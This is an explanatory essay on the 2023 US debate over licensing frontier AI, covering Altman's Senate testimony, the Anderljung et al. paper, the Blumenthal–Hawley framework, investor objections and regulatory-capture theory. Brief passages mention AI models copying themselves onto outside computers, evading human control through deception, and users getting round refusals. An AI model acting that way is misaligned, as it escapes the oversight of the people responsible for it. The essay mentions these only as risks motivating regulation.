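# Telecom, Banking and Health Regulation as Arguments Against AI Licensing in 2023

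## What was AI licensing, and who proposed it in 2023?

Under AI licensing, a company would need a government's permission to train or release a very powerful AI model, and the government could later withdraw that permission. Governments already regulate banks, airlines, power stations and drug makers this way. The idea reached the US Congress in the spring of 2023, about six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models. In July a group of researchers, some of them employees of the leading AI companies, published a longer case for rules of this kind. In September two senators put licensing first in their outline for a law. Several prominent technology investors replied that licences would protect the companies already in the lead.

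That reply depends on a few terms from economics. An incumbent is a company already established in a market. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than incumbents. For example, Google could handle a year of paperwork that might put a start-up with ten employees out of business. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify it. Most people in the 2023 debate called such models "open source".

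### Permission first, or penalties afterwards

Licensing is the strictest of several tools available to lawmakers. Suppose a company has trained a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under a registration rule, the company must tell the government that the model exists. Under a disclosure rule, it must report what it knows about the model, much as publicly traded companies must file their accounts. In an audit, outsiders compare the company's safety practices with a standard. The company could satisfy all three requirements and still release the model. Under liability rules, people harmed by the model can sue, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make the company careful beforehand. Under licensing, the company cannot legally release the model until a regulator approves the release.

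The tools combine easily, since an agency that issues licences will usually require registration, reports and audits as conditions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a government can license either the activity or the company. A bank is licensed as a company, while a new drug needs its own review before sale, however good its maker's record. This product-by-product licensing is called approval regulation. The 2023 proposals differed on which kind of licensing to use and were seldom explicit about it.

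### The hearing of 16 May

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI. In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman cautiously asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, wording that left room for something much milder than a licence.

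Altman went further in his spoken answers. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away, even if that put a company out of business.

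John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, and Altman's answer is the clearest statement of his plan. He would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He would also write safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Marcus wanted something closer to drug approval, in which a developer must show outside reviewers that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before millions of people use it. Montgomery's company, IBM, instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions. She told Graham that she did not think the country needed an agency for the technology itself, though she allowed that some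 tools might "potentially" need a licence.

Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licensing scheme was meant for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023. He was unsure how far off such AI was. Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him for a definition that could go into a statute. Altman said the easiest would be a compute threshold, which would apply a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. He preferred a list of capabilities, and offered two off the cuff, the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before training starts, but may learn what the model can do only by testing it afterwards.

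Altman also used the threshold to answer worries about competition, saying that start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below it could work under lighter rules. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China pulled ahead, or impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, warning that an agency might give the appearance of action while "we just keep out the little players".

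Two supporters of licensing thus raised the investors' main objection at the same hearing where Altman made his proposal, and the senators raised it too. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the session, said that "rules can enable the big guys to get bigger", and that companies would outmaneuver any agency that lacked scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he counted the Food and Drug Administration among the agencies with such a record. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, said of agencies that "they usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that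 the threat of a suit is a powerful tool.

Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether a few companies would control the field. Altman expected that only a small number would train frontier models, because of the resources required, and he saw some benefit in the public having fewer developers to watch. He treated this concentration as a result of the technology itself, while the investors feared that regulation would entrench it. A high threshold would exempt small companies, but a start-up that grew to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would need a license.

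### Why supporters did not want to wait for the harm

Senators from both parties gave a historical reason for acting early on AI. Congress had not regulated social media in its first years, and a law known as Section 230 largely shielded platforms from lawsuits over what their users posted. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the results and did not want to repeat the mistake. Welch cited older examples, the commissions that Congress had set up for the railroads and Wall Street. Supporters and opponents of licensing both argued from the history of regulation in 2023, but they drew on different episodes.

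The technical reasons come from Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which is relevant to what critics later said about who gains from licensing, although the paper warns that no author or employer necessarily endorsed all of it. The paper uses "frontier AI" in a slightly narrower sense than the one given above, for highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples are models that let a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons, spread persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model then in use had reached that point.

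They gave three reasons why punishing developers after an accident might not be enough:

- **Dangerous abilities can appear without warning.** Overall performance improves smoothly as models grow, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes arrived abruptly. (Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as the paper acknowledges.) Users also keep finding new abilities after release. Simply asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably.
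- **Safeguards leak.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and people find wordings that get around the refusals.
- **Models spread.** In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

The third reason matters most to the argument. A regulator can fine a drug company and order a bad batch off the shelves, but it cannot recover a file that thousands of strangers have copied. The paper's evidence on copying is suggestive but fairly thin. The paper notes that its cases are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless. In one case, a Stanford group tried to recreate ChatGPT for under $600, but the resulting model did not match the original. The argument therefore rests on a forecast that a future model would be both dangerous and easy to copy.

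Anderljung and colleagues recommended licensing more cautiously than their critics sometimes acknowledged. They began with voluntary standards and certification, moved on to legal duties backed by fines, and reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They wrote that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. If licensing became necessary, the government might license wide release, as it does with drugs. It might also license development, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use new models internally first. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. Anderljung and colleagues cited two precedents: experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before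 anyone may test them, and the federal programme that controls who may possess dangerous pathogens.

To decide which models to cover, the paper tentatively suggested a compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. This was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. The threshold is simple and objective, and because computation is expensive, a developer who reaches it can probably afford to comply. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly powerful models. Someone could also take an open-weight model from below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. One remedy the paper suggested was to lower the threshold over time by a formula.

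Open-weight models posed the hardest problem for any scheme with a revocable licence. A regulator can order a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but revoking the licence achieves very little once the model's parameters are public. The paper called open release an important public good that lowers costs and lets academics scrutinise large models, but suggested holding back potentially dangerous frontier models until their developers could show that release was safe.

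The paper also acknowledges the risk of regulatory capture. It argues that regulators who know less than the companies they oversee come to depend on them, and that rules drawing on company expertise may favour company interests. Even an expert regulator can strengthen incumbents, and licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences. The proposed countermeasures include subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and waiting periods before officials may take jobs in the industry. These are plausible, but the paper does not examine how they have worked elsewhere. That omission is notable because two of the industries it cites as models for licensing, banking and drug manufacturing, are among those the investors would cite as warnings.

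Some people with no stake in an AI company also supported licensing. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, in favour of a licensing regime, and cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans backed having a regulator approve certain AI systems before release. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency, in part "to license AI software".

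### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for a US AI Act on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, would set up an independent oversight body and require companies to register with it if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, companies would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing their data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The outline also included Hawley's proposal to let people sue when AI systems breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm.

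The outline covers more systems than Altman had asked for. It gives GPT-4 as its example of a general-purpose model, although Altman had told the senators in May that licensing was not meant for existing systems. It contains no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. To prevent regulatory capture, it proposes strict conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff. Those rules address officials who hope for industry jobs, but not the cost of compliance. The outline also gives no grounds for refusing or revoking a licence, so it is unclear how high a barrier to entry the senators had in mind.

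Blumenthal defended the plan at a hearing the following week. In his opening statement, published by his office as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he compared AI to a horse that, once out of the barn, would be even harder to contain than social media. He told colleagues who thought existing law was sufficient that safety rules for airlines and drugs had not made separate rules for cars and medical devices unnecessary. He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the outline as proposed but not enacted. The two senators later returned with a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would require developers of advanced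 AI to submit their systems for testing before release and would penalize those who did not.

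## What did investors argue from the history of regulation?

Investors first replied within days of the May hearing. They argued that US regulation of telecom, banking and health care, though meant to protect the public, had strengthened the largest companies in each industry, and that an AI licence would do the same for OpenAI and Google. Bill Gurley gave the fullest version in a September 2023 talk called "2,851 Miles", named after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. Marc Andreessen (2023) had made a shorter case in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, and Elad Gil added another in *AI Regulation* soon after Gurley's talk. All three are venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies.

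### Gurley's talk

Gurley had worked in venture capital since 1998 and had backed Uber and Zillow at the firm Benchmark. He spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, an event tied to a technology podcast hosted by investors. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, recorded the lines that people remember. The machine-generated notes on TubeGraph, a website that covers podcasts, contain some garbled figures but are useful for following the order of Gurley's argument.

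He began with his own first dealings with Washington. As a software investor, he had seen no reason to talk to the government until a problem required it. According to TubeGraph, one congressman expected $5,000 cheques from ten or twelve people in return for a meeting, and some of the donors were spouses who did not need to attend.

Gurley's next story was about Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment that made equipment for citywide Wi-Fi. Mayors wanted to offer free Wi-Fi in their downtown areas, and Verizon and Comcast lobbied Pennsylvania's legislature for bills that would protect them from the free service. He then turned to the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Congress had passed it to increase competition, but Gurley said it left the four largest companies with a much larger share of the market.

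Gurley cited George Stigler, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1982. Stigler wrote that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Gurley summarized this as "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" and had the audience shout it back. He argued that companies buy influence with campaign money, time spent around officials and jobs for those who leave government, and that in return they get limits on who may enter the market or protection for their prices.

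Gurley also cited a 1999 Morgan Stanley study, which found that landmark regulation tends to raise returns for the largest companies in an industry. This was his broadest evidence, since it did not depend on cases he had picked himself. But returns could rise simply because investors pay more for a company once they know what the rules will be.

Gurley gave three more examples. He blamed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, for a collapse in the number of new banks. A 2009 stimulus law paid doctors to adopt electronic health records, and he suspected that officials had based the list of required features on the software of Epic Systems, the market leader. During the Covid pandemic, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only a few makers of rapid tests, and Americans paid several times what Germans paid. The health-records case is the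 closest to AI because the government decided what the software had to do. Start-ups usually enter a market with a simple product that does a few things well, and they can't do that when a long list of features is required.

Then Gurley put a *New York Times* headline about Altman's testimony on the screen. "Sam's just getting started," he said. "He wants regulation, too." In Stigler's theory, a market leader asks for regulation because it expects to gain from it. The request alone doesn't prove that motive, since an executive who sincerely feared the technology would have made the same request.

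Gurley's most specific charge was that the incumbents meeting with the government were spreading a negative message about open source "because they know it's their biggest threat". With a free open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 2, which he called "super interesting", a start-up can compete without paying to train a large model from scratch.

An interview that Mollman quotes gives this charge some support. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* in March 2023 that it would be "a bad idea" to open-source extremely powerful AI, because people could eventually use it to do great harm. But he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping models closed. The admission was fairly candid, but it concerned OpenAI's own products and does not show what the company was telling officials. Altman had told the senators that he did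 not want to slow down open-source projects, but that they would still have "to comply with things".

The talk ended with the claim behind its title, that Silicon Valley succeeded because it was so far from Washington. In the discussion afterwards, Gurley addressed Altman's proposed agency. According to TubeGraph, he argued that because AI was at the leading edge of all software, an agency with power over AI would end up running the software industry, which would come to resemble pharmaceuticals or defence contracting. Altman had asked for something much narrower, but the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, published only days earlier, already went further than he had, so Gurley had some reason to expect the proposed scope to grow.

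His remedies were mostly about money in politics, and none addressed what a government should do about an AI model that can help someone make a virus. He wanted "massive transparency", with every donation made public as soon as the cheque arrives, along the lines of OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money. He called the movement of people between government and industry a serious problem, and thought Congress should adopt the medical principle of first doing no harm. NotesCast's *All-In Summit* (2023) also lists the British rule that the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's costs.

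Gurley had made part of this argument in Washington 14 years earlier, so he did not invent it for the AI debate. In *FCC National Broadband Workshop Current Experiences and Trends*, Gurley (2009) told the Federal Communications Commission that venture capitalists were giving up on telecom equipment. He also argued that open spectrum, meaning radio frequencies that anyone may use without a licence, led to investment and innovation, and he asked for stimulus policies that did not put smaller cities at a disadvantage. In 2009 he was asking officials for better rules, but by 2023 he had concluded that the country was not very good at making them.

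### Bootleggers, Baptists and the podcast

On 6 June, three weeks after Altman's testimony, Andreessen, of Andreessen Horowitz, published an argument about who wants AI regulation. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Bootleggers and Baptists". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers made fortunes from it. In AI, Andreessen argued, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that faced no competition from start-ups or open-source projects.

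Andreessen uses banking as his precedent. After 2008, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed Dodd-Frank. In his account, the big banks took over the reform for their own purposes and are "much, much larger now" as a result.

Andreessen said this argument holds even when the Baptists are right about the danger, because the bootleggers use them as cover and get the law they want. He also dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a "category error", on the grounds that a computer program has no goals of its own. But he agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. Such misuse was a large part of the case that Anderljung and colleagues made for licensing. Andreessen could not simply deny that risk, so on this point his case against licensing depended more on the lesson from history.

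He also uses the word "bootlegger" rather broadly. In his view, anyone who receives a salary or a grant for warning about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". By that test, almost no expert who supports AI rules would count as disinterested, and an investor in AI companies who opposes them hardly would either.

Andreessen also drew on social media, but his lesson was the opposite of the one drawn by the senators who regretted leaving the platforms alone. He thought governments and activists had constantly pressed the platforms to remove content. He argued that once a system exists for restricting the worst material, officials and pressure groups keep demanding that it cover more, and he expected the same with AI. This objection is about censorship, and it would apply even if the rules did not benefit the largest companies.

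The investors who host *All-In* disagreed about Altman's proposal when they discussed it on 19 May, three days after the hearing. According to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E129* (2023), a machine-generated digest, David Sacks viewed the proposal as regulatory capture, while Chamath Palihapitiya supported thoughtful oversight. David Friedberg said models were becoming smaller and more widespread, which would make them harder to regulate.

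Friedberg's point is in tension with the fear of regulatory capture, because a licence can't keep out all competition if anyone can run a capable model at home. Licensing might still hurt start-ups, since a company with offices, investors and business customers can't ignore the law as an anonymous hobbyist can.

Sacks later became the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and still held the same view. In *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z, he and Andreessen discussed a "regulatory capture playbook" that they attributed to certain AI companies.

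### The argument in seven steps

None of the investors set the argument out formally. Put together, their statements come to roughly this:

1. The companies asking for AI licences already lead the market.
2. Following rules costs money, and the cost weighs more heavily on a small company than on a large one.
3. Large companies also have the money and contacts to shape the rules, and officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to go along.
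4. In telecom, banking and health care, regulation strengthened the largest companies and kept newcomers out.
5. AI is similar enough to those industries for the same thing to happen.
6. A licence would therefore protect companies such as OpenAI and Google from start-ups and open-weight models.
7. The loss of that competition would do more harm than the licence would prevent, so the government should not require one, at least for now.

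Altman's sincerity matters less here than the speakers' rhetoric suggests, because a licence would cost a start-up just as much whether he wanted it for honest or selfish reasons. Gil came close to saying this. He was not surprised that the main incumbents favoured regulation that would lock in their position, but he also thought that many people in AI were sincere and unusually forward-looking about the risks of their own work. He considered them naive, since most had never dealt with a regulator. Some imagined that the government would gather the smartest people in AI and let them set policy, whereas a company that goes to the FDA may get a different answer depending on which group of officials it meets.

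The investors focused mostly on the history and said much less about whether training an AI model is like running a telephone network or selling a drug. If it isn't, the precedents are weak evidence against AI licensing.

The conclusion also depends on an estimate of the danger, and Gil's was quite different from Andreessen's. Gil called himself "a short term AI optimist, and a long term AI doomer". He expected AI to threaten human existence over decades, and favored regulating it once the threat became real. Until then he wanted only narrow measures, such as export controls on advanced chip technology and a requirement that companies report harms and near misses to a regulator, often in confidence, much as airlines do. He thought existing law already did a good deal to cover misinformation, bias and similar problems.

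Waiting for the right moment to regulate works only if someone can recognise it in time, and Anderljung and colleagues had given reasons to doubt this. Incident reports would help with dangers that build up through smaller accidents, but would help little if the first accident were a catastrophe.

### Protecting incumbents or stopping an industry

The 2023 speakers often combined two separate claims: that regulation protects incumbents and that it stops progress altogether. The two claims still appeared together in August 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down and ending in capture. He added that people outside that circle see regulation as a check on corporate power, and he thought both views were too simple (Fortune, 2026).

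Gil argues that regulation favours incumbents because it raises the cost of entering a market, as clinical trials do for drug makers, and because regulators become beholden to the industry. He also thinks the regulator has blocked the nuclear power industry as a whole. He says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set up in 1975, has not approved a new reactor design since the 1970s, and that nuclear power's share of American electricity has fallen to 18 per cent while France's has stayed at about 70.

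The statement about reactor designs is wrong. The commission certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design in 2006, and a reactor of that type began commercial operation in Georgia in July 2023, shortly before the essay appeared. The broader point still holds, since American utilities have completed very few new reactors in recent decades. Gil blames regulation for this, but he also mentions bad publicity, and lobbying by environmentalists and the oil industry.

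Nuclear power is also a poor example of capture. A regulator that served the reactor builders would have approved their reactors. If AI licensing slowed the industry as nuclear regulation did, OpenAI would be among the losers, and Altman's request for licensing would look like a blunder instead of a clever move against competitors. Altman himself had warned the senators about such a slowdown.

The distinction also affects which remedy would work. If licences protect incumbents, Congress could exempt small developers or help them pay for compliance, but neither step would speed up an agency that approves almost nothing. A legal deadline for decisions might speed it up, but it would not reduce a large company's influence over the rules.

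Much of Gil's other evidence concerns slow progress. He credited looser rules for the arrival of Covid vaccines in less than a year and made a similar argument about penicillin in the Second World War. Both cases involved more than deregulation, and by Gil's own account Churchill had made the search for a treatment a national mandate. Gil also predicted that strict American rules would push AI development abroad, as he believed was happening with cryptocurrency. Muddu Sudhakar, who runs the AI company Aisera, similarly warned in an email to Fortune (2023) that heavy-handed rules would weaken the United States against foreign competitors with government support.

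Gurley and Gil also both pointed out that health care and education have become more expensive, while lightly regulated goods such as software and toys have become cheaper. This pattern fits either claim, but it could also have arisen without regulation. Teaching and nursing take a lot of labour, so their cost tends to rise with wages, while machines keep making toys more cheaply. Gil notes that his price chart probably ignores inflation, which would exaggerate the increases.

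### What the investors stood to gain

Gurley accused the AI leaders of arguing from self-interest, but he could be suspected of the same. As Mollman noted, venture capitalists might benefit if the start-ups they own can challenge the leaders more easily. Free models also help those start-ups. Andreessen, Paul Graham of the start-up investor Y Combinator and Reid Hoffman of the venture firm Greylock signed a public statement in support of Llama 2, and the statement suited their business interests as well as any principles they held. The Tropos story was about Benchmark's own investment. Gil does not list his AI investments in his essay.

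Gurley's personal stake may have been smaller than his title suggests. Mollman calls him a general partner at Benchmark, but he was stepping back from the firm, according to a May 2023 headline on Fortune's *Bill Gurley* page. Investors also don't always gain from open competition. Someone with shares in dozens of small AI companies wants entry to be easy, but a large investor in OpenAI might benefit from a licence that kept competitors out.

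A reader of Packy McCormick's newsletter Not Boring asked whether lobbying to limit regulation of one's own business is also a form of capture. It can be under the usual definition, because a company that blocks a useful rule for its own benefit steers regulation away from the public interest, just as it would by writing the rule to suit itself. McCormick replied that the well-funded AI companies were doing the opposite by asking for more regulation in a form that benefited them.

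### Start-ups that won in regulated markets

The most practical reply to Gurley came from Steve Blank, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who agreed with most of the diagnosis. Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, wrote that regulatory capture and rent-seeking, the pursuit of profit through political favours, "strangle innovation in its crib". He told founders that regulated markets are rigged against them. But he thought it was bad advice to stay away from Washington, because start-ups had entered such markets and won. Uber, on whose board Gurley had sat, took on local taxi licensing. Airbnb took on zoning laws, and Tesla took on state rules about who may sell cars. SpaceX competed with United Launch Alliance, the established supplier of military launches.

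Blank told start-ups to plan their lobbying from the first day, work out who influences whom, and choose investors who have dealt with regulators before. He also doubted that the technology industry was still remote from Washington. By his count, large technology companies spent $124 million on lobbying and campaign contributions in the 2020 election and had 333 registered lobbyists. Government had also helped Silicon Valley. Forests Over Trees' *Regulation and the Revolving Door*, a newsletter article broadly sympathetic to Gurley, credits the Defense Department with the internet and GPS.

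Blank's examples refute the slogan if it means that regulation always keeps newcomers out, but they are less reassuring about an AI licence. Taxi, zoning and car-dealer rules are state or local, so a company can start where the rules are loose and win customers who will defend it elsewhere. Blank lists begging for forgiveness, instead of asking for permission, among a start-up's strategic choices. A federal licence would apply in every city, so a company could not start where the rules were looser, and one that trained a frontier model without a licence would be breaking the law from the outset.

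SpaceX is a closer parallel. American companies need a federal licence to launch a rocket, and SpaceX overtook the incumbents under that system. But it had a rich founder and a government customer with good reason to want cheaper launches, advantages few AI start-ups could count on.

Blank adds that these companies built "impenetrable moats" around their businesses in the process. This partly supports Gurley, since a start-up that has overcome a barrier has good reason to want it kept in place for later competitors. The two men hardly disagreed on AI policy. Blank also opposed premature regulation, and he compared the AI leaders to AT&T, which argued in 1921 that telephone service worked best as a monopoly and then held a government-approved monopoly for 63 years. He suspected that the AI companies had gone to Congress to "lock-in their lead" in the same way.

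Another reader of Not Boring complained that Gurley had generalized about all of Washington from a few flagrant cases of capture. Gil does give an example on the other side, the FDA's food rules, which he says can protect people from disease outbreaks. Blank also chose his winners with hindsight, and few people remember the start-ups that gave up when they faced a taxi commission. Examples on either side show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or which kinds of rule make it more likely.

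## When does regulation protect the companies it governs?

Economists have argued for half a century about which rules help the companies that must follow them. The theory behind Gurley's talk comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which treated regulation as something an industry buys from politicians. The usual view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. Many economists had denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and trucks, for favouring the railroads. Stigler replied that this was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, because the commission was serving the people whose political support it depended on.

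Stigler allowed exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, which plainly hurt the companies that made them. He said his thesis held only "as a rule", a qualification Gurley dropped from his slogan.

### What an industry can get from the state

Governments, unlike companies, can lawfully force people to do things. Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from that power, and the most obvious is a cash subsidy. US airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. But a subsidy attracts new companies, which then share it.

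An industry with enough political power will therefore try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since Congress created it in 1938. Interstate trucking companies also needed a federal certificate. Freight by truck grew greatly after the war, yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959. When Stigler wrote, applicants were still filing more than 5,000 requests a year for certificates.

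Industries also want the government to hold back substitutes, as butter producers want it to suppress margarine, and to fix prices, because companies in a protected market can still undercut one another. An AI licence would control entry to the market, while Gurley's complaint about the campaign against open-source models was about substitutes.

Voters have little reason to fight regulation that protects companies when it costs each of them only a small amount. Stigler's main example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figure cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Hardly anyone would change their vote over $25 or spend an evening learning how the quota worked, and each voter has to judge a party on hundreds of issues at once. An oil refiner had far more at stake and could afford lobbyists and campaign contributions. A politician who opposed the quota would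 therefore face determined opposition from refiners and gain little support from voters.

Having few members also helps an industry lobby for favourable laws. Each company benefits from such a law even if it paid nothing towards the lobbying, so a crowded industry has trouble raising the money. Stigler thought concentrated industries could probably spend more on politics, though he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how such groups behave.

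But the largest companies do not always gain the most. Small companies have votes and sympathetic congressmen, and they often have more influence over a regulator than over a market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent. This counts against the investors' claim that regulation strengthens the biggest companies in an industry. Stigler claimed that an industry gains at the expense of its customers and of outsiders who want to join it.

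### Trucks and barbers

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, where railroads mainly carried long-distance freight and so had less to fear from them, and where the roads could bear the load. A regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor, supported all three predictions for four-wheel trucks and explained about half of the variation in limits among the 48 states. For six-wheel trucks it explained only a quarter, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to rule out chance.

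His most striking evidence was a pair of state laws. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for that rule. But the rule hurt the companies it governed, which were truckers. The railroads had used regulation against a competitor, which is somewhat different from an industry acquiring its own regulation. Road quality, meanwhile, is what a state would consider if it honestly wanted to protect its highways.

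Stigler also looked up the year each state first licensed each of eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and veterinarians. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities, because its members could organise more easily. The nine statistically significant estimates were all in the direction he predicted, but more than half of the estimates were not significant, and Stigler called the results "not robust". He also found that licensed professions earned more, averaging $8,741 in 1960 against $5,768 for unlicensed ones. However, a licence that keeps out competitors should itself raise incomes, and Stigler assumed that the licensed professions had been better paid before licensing.

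Fifty years later, a critique in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, called this evidence crude and "far from compelling" because it consisted of two brief case studies and some basic regressions. Stigler had claimed only "a modicum" of support from his comparison of occupations. Events also soon went against him when Congress ended the control of airline entry in 1978 and loosened the rules on trucking in 1980, although both systems had protected incumbents for decades.

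### Regulators who also need consumers

*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, published in 1976 by Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, made an important amendment to Stigler's theory. In Peltzman's model, a regulator who sets a price wants political support from both consumers and the industry. Support, M(p, π), falls as the price p rises, because consumers object, and grows with the industry's profit π. The regulator does best at the price where a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from the industry.

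A hypothetical example shows why neither consumers nor companies get everything they want. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, and at a price of p dollars people buy 10 − p million units. A monopolist would charge $6, sell 4 million units and earn $16 million. If the regulator cuts the price to $5.50, consumers save 50 cents per unit, while profit falls only to $15.75 million. Now suppose competition has already pushed the price down to $2, leaving no profit. Raising it by 50 cents would earn the industry $3.75 million. The regulator therefore has reason to lower a monopoly's price and raise a competitive industry's price, and will normally settle in between.

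On this account, regulation helps an industry most if its companies were competing hard before the rules arrived, and may well hurt an existing monopoly. So "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent" is too simple even within the Chicago tradition that Gurley was quoting. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) concluded that the "strong form" of capture theory soon gave way to a theory of bargaining among several interests. The expectation remains that regulators will always hear from the industry, while any other group has to organise before it can compete for their attention.

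Peltzman later conceded that the theory fits some kinds of regulation better than others. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepted it for trucking and occupational licences but said it was harder to apply to the "social regulation" that spread around the time Stigler was writing, especially environmental rules. The blog's own view is that capture is more plausible where the government sets prices and conditions of entry. The AI proposals of 2023 had features of both kinds, since they aimed at safety by controlling entry.

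### How a moral cause can help a business

Bruce Yandle's idea, which Andreessen borrowed in 2023, helps explain the cases that troubled Peltzman by showing how companies can profit from a rule that other people want for good reasons. Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew quite a lot. The industry representatives surprised him more, because some were afraid that he would succeed in removing costly rules.

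Yandle's own example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, not Prohibition. These laws help bootleggers by shutting their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, which the bootleggers could never do.

Yandle also thought that regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules are easier to enforce and leave less room for error. For instance, regulators told petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. A uniform rule can benefit a large company if its smaller competitors find it harder to follow.

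The theory can't show whether the Baptists are right. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers at the same time. Yandle himself called the original a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

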